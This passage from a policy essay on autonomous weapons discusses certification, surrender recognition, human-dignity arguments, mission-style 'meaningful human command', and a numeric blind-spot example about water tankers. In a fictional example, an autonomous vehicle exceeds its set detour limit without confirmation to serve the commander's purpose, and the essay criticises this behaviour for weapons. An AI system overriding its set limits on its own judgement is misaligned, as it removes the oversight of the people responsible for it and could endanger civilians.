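A commander can also avoid using a weapon where it is known to perform badly. For example, anti-radiation missiles generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* calls an attack on a civilian transmitter predictable misbehaviour and places the fault with the people who used the missile in the wrong place. On this view, good average performance does not justify a particular attack if the commander knows, or should know, that the weapon performs badly in those surroundings. A certificate would have to list such surroundings as well as give a score.

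### Who would certify

In 2019 Cummings wanted manufacturers and the armed services that buy their weapons to certify those weapons to international standards, which did not yet exist. She also wanted to end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. This would give manufacturers a financial reason to look for faults, though it might also make them less willing to report any they found.

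By 2026 the United States had cut its testing staff, and Cummings hoped that the UN, NATO and interested countries would develop the test protocols together. She points out that airlines solved problems with cockpit automation in the 1990s partly by sharing accident reports. Armed forces have more reason than airlines to keep failures secret, but allies could agree on test methods without publishing results.

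Others want certification in addition to human control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, proposes that Congress require military AI to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard document would list each product's tests, known failures and suitable uses. ARI reasons that designers largely determine the conditions for oversight before a weapon reaches its users. It would still allow fully autonomous attacks only as an exception for particular missions. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US military, also makes certification one pillar of a framework for using autonomous weapons.

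Since suppliers often retrain their software, the certifier would also need the power to withdraw a certificate issued before the contract.

### Targets that change after launch

An attack that was lawful when the commander approved it may become unlawful before the munition arrives. For example, a rocket launcher's crew may climb out with their hands up two minutes after the munition takes off, and international law forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered. A target such as a warehouse will probably not change during the flight.

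Sparrow explains that surrender would be harder for a machine to recognise than a tank, because the signals vary between armies and types of unit and express an intention. Some soldiers also fake surrender, which is a war crime, so the machine would have to tell real intentions from false ones.

Sparrow considers several ways to stop autonomous weapons from attacking soldiers who are surrendering. Troops could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but militias might not have them, and soldiers who lost theirs could not surrender. The weapon could attack only units that are firing, but the enemy would learn to stop firing when the weapon was near. Sparrow prefers to limit autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises. Tank crews, for example, usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside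 the tank, which software might learn to recognise. In air combat, there is no agreed way to surrender.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives an example in which a commander could arguably make all the necessary judgements before the attack. A drone clears an enemy trench within a small area and a short time, with nothing civilian there. Gunners who shell a trench don't make a new judgement for every shell either. Soldiers in the trench might still try to surrender, but neither the drone nor a shell could respond to that.

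Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight" leash from those on a "long" one by how much they can do on their own between release and impact. A munition that searches a road for 40 minutes is on a much longer leash than a shell.

### A person for every attack

Some critics would reject a certified weapon however rarely it made mistakes. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes the main principle of meaningful human control as people having the final say over lethal choices and bearing moral responsibility for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out the view that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity whatever the outcome. On this view, if a crew and a software system each killed someone through the same mistake, the software's victim would suffer an additional wrong because nobody had considered whether to kill that person.

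The main reply is that this respect could lead to more deaths. Machines don't feel the fear or anger that can drive soldiers to commit war crimes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the objection that, if machines killed fewer civilians, banning them might preserve "moral purity" while letting more people die. Another reply is that armed forces already delegate some lethal decisions to automatic air defences.

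Heller (2023) finds in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that nearly every critique of these weapons includes the idea that killer robots are unacceptable because they are not human. He challenges both the moral version of this idea and the prediction that machines could never obey the laws of war. Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* and object to comparing humans and machines in the abstract.

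The argument from dignity has some force when a person really examines the target, but much less when an operator has six seconds and approves almost everything. The victim then receives hardly more consideration than if the software had decided alone. Anyone who makes this argument should therefore insist that operators have enough time and a clear picture of the target, and accept that the weapon must not fire when the link fails. As Sparrow points out, these conditions sacrifice two of the main military advantages of autonomy, speed and the ability to work without communications.

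Even so, a lower error rate cannot refute the argument, because the argument is not about errors. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, separates the question of what makes human control effective for safety from that of moral responsibility. Certification could answer the safety question and still leave the question of moral responsibility open.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", which places responsibility with the military organisation as a whole. They build on mission command, a practice in which commanders say what they want and why, set limits, and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. A machine would have similar freedom within "certified and bounded" limits. The proposal is attractive partly because such a machine could keep working under jamming.

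This approach depends on certification, so it is largely compatible with Cummings's proposal. It adds a commander who knows the machine's limits, joint training for people and machines, and a unit that remains accountable for the result.

In one fictional example, a ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall purpose was to save the soldier. The commander approves this afterwards.

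Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and it probably is for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A munition that exceeded its limits to serve the commander's wider purpose might leave its search area to chase a launcher into a village. The machine would have to be unable to override limits on the use of force, particularly when it had lost contact.

The approach also assumes that the organisation has good procedures. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, with 30 seconds for the legal officer to advise. Published Australian doctrine has no standard for this, so the commander improvises a procedure. The article suggests written procedures, such as a second approver for riskier strikes and a review afterwards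 that records which model the unit used. Without them, command may amount to one officer guessing under pressure, and if only the unit is held accountable, no individual may have to answer for a mistake.

### A better machine with a blind spot

Consider a machine that makes half as many mistakes as crews do, but mostly about water tankers, whose long cylinders look like missile tubes. These are the average results for 1,000 civilian vehicles on one district's roads:

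| Civilian vehicles | Number | Crews would attack | Machine would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tankers | 50 | 1 | 9 |
| Others | 950 | 19 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |

The machine passes a test based on the overall average. But in a drier district where 300 of the 1,000 vehicles are tankers, it would attack about 55 vehicles, while crews would still attack 20. The machine does worse than crews once tankers make up more than about 11 per cent of traffic.

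Cummings asks for better performance "in similar circumstances", so her proposal doesn't have to accept average performance as enough. A strict certifier who knew about the tankers could approve the machine only for places where tankers don't go, and the commander would have to confirm before each mission that there were none on the roads. If the certifier didn't know about them, he or she would approve a weapon that was nine times as dangerous to tanker drivers as a human crew would be.

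Someone who requires a human judgement in every attack would not let the machine attack alone in either district, even if it never made a mistake. They could still let it suggest targets. If an operator with a crew's error rate also had to agree to each attack, and the operator and the machine made their mistakes independently, together they would attack on average only about 0.2 of the 1,000 vehicles in the first district, but would also miss more launchers.

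Under meaningful human command, the decision would depend on what the unit knew and which limits it could enforce. A commander who knew about the tankers could send the machine to a road the tankers never use, limit it to 20 minutes, and set a boundary it could not cross. Knowing only that the machine made half as many mistakes as crews would give the commander no reason to take these precautions.

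Using the machine in the first district may also be unfair to tanker drivers. It halves the overall danger, so people who did not know what they would be driving might all prefer it. But tanker drivers would face nine times the risk so that everyone else could be safer. It seems unreasonable to ask this of them when a commander could use a crew or choose another road. A certifier could protect them by requiring the machine to perform as well as crews on each common type of civilian vehicle. For tankers, showing this would take about 150 independent trials without a mistake.
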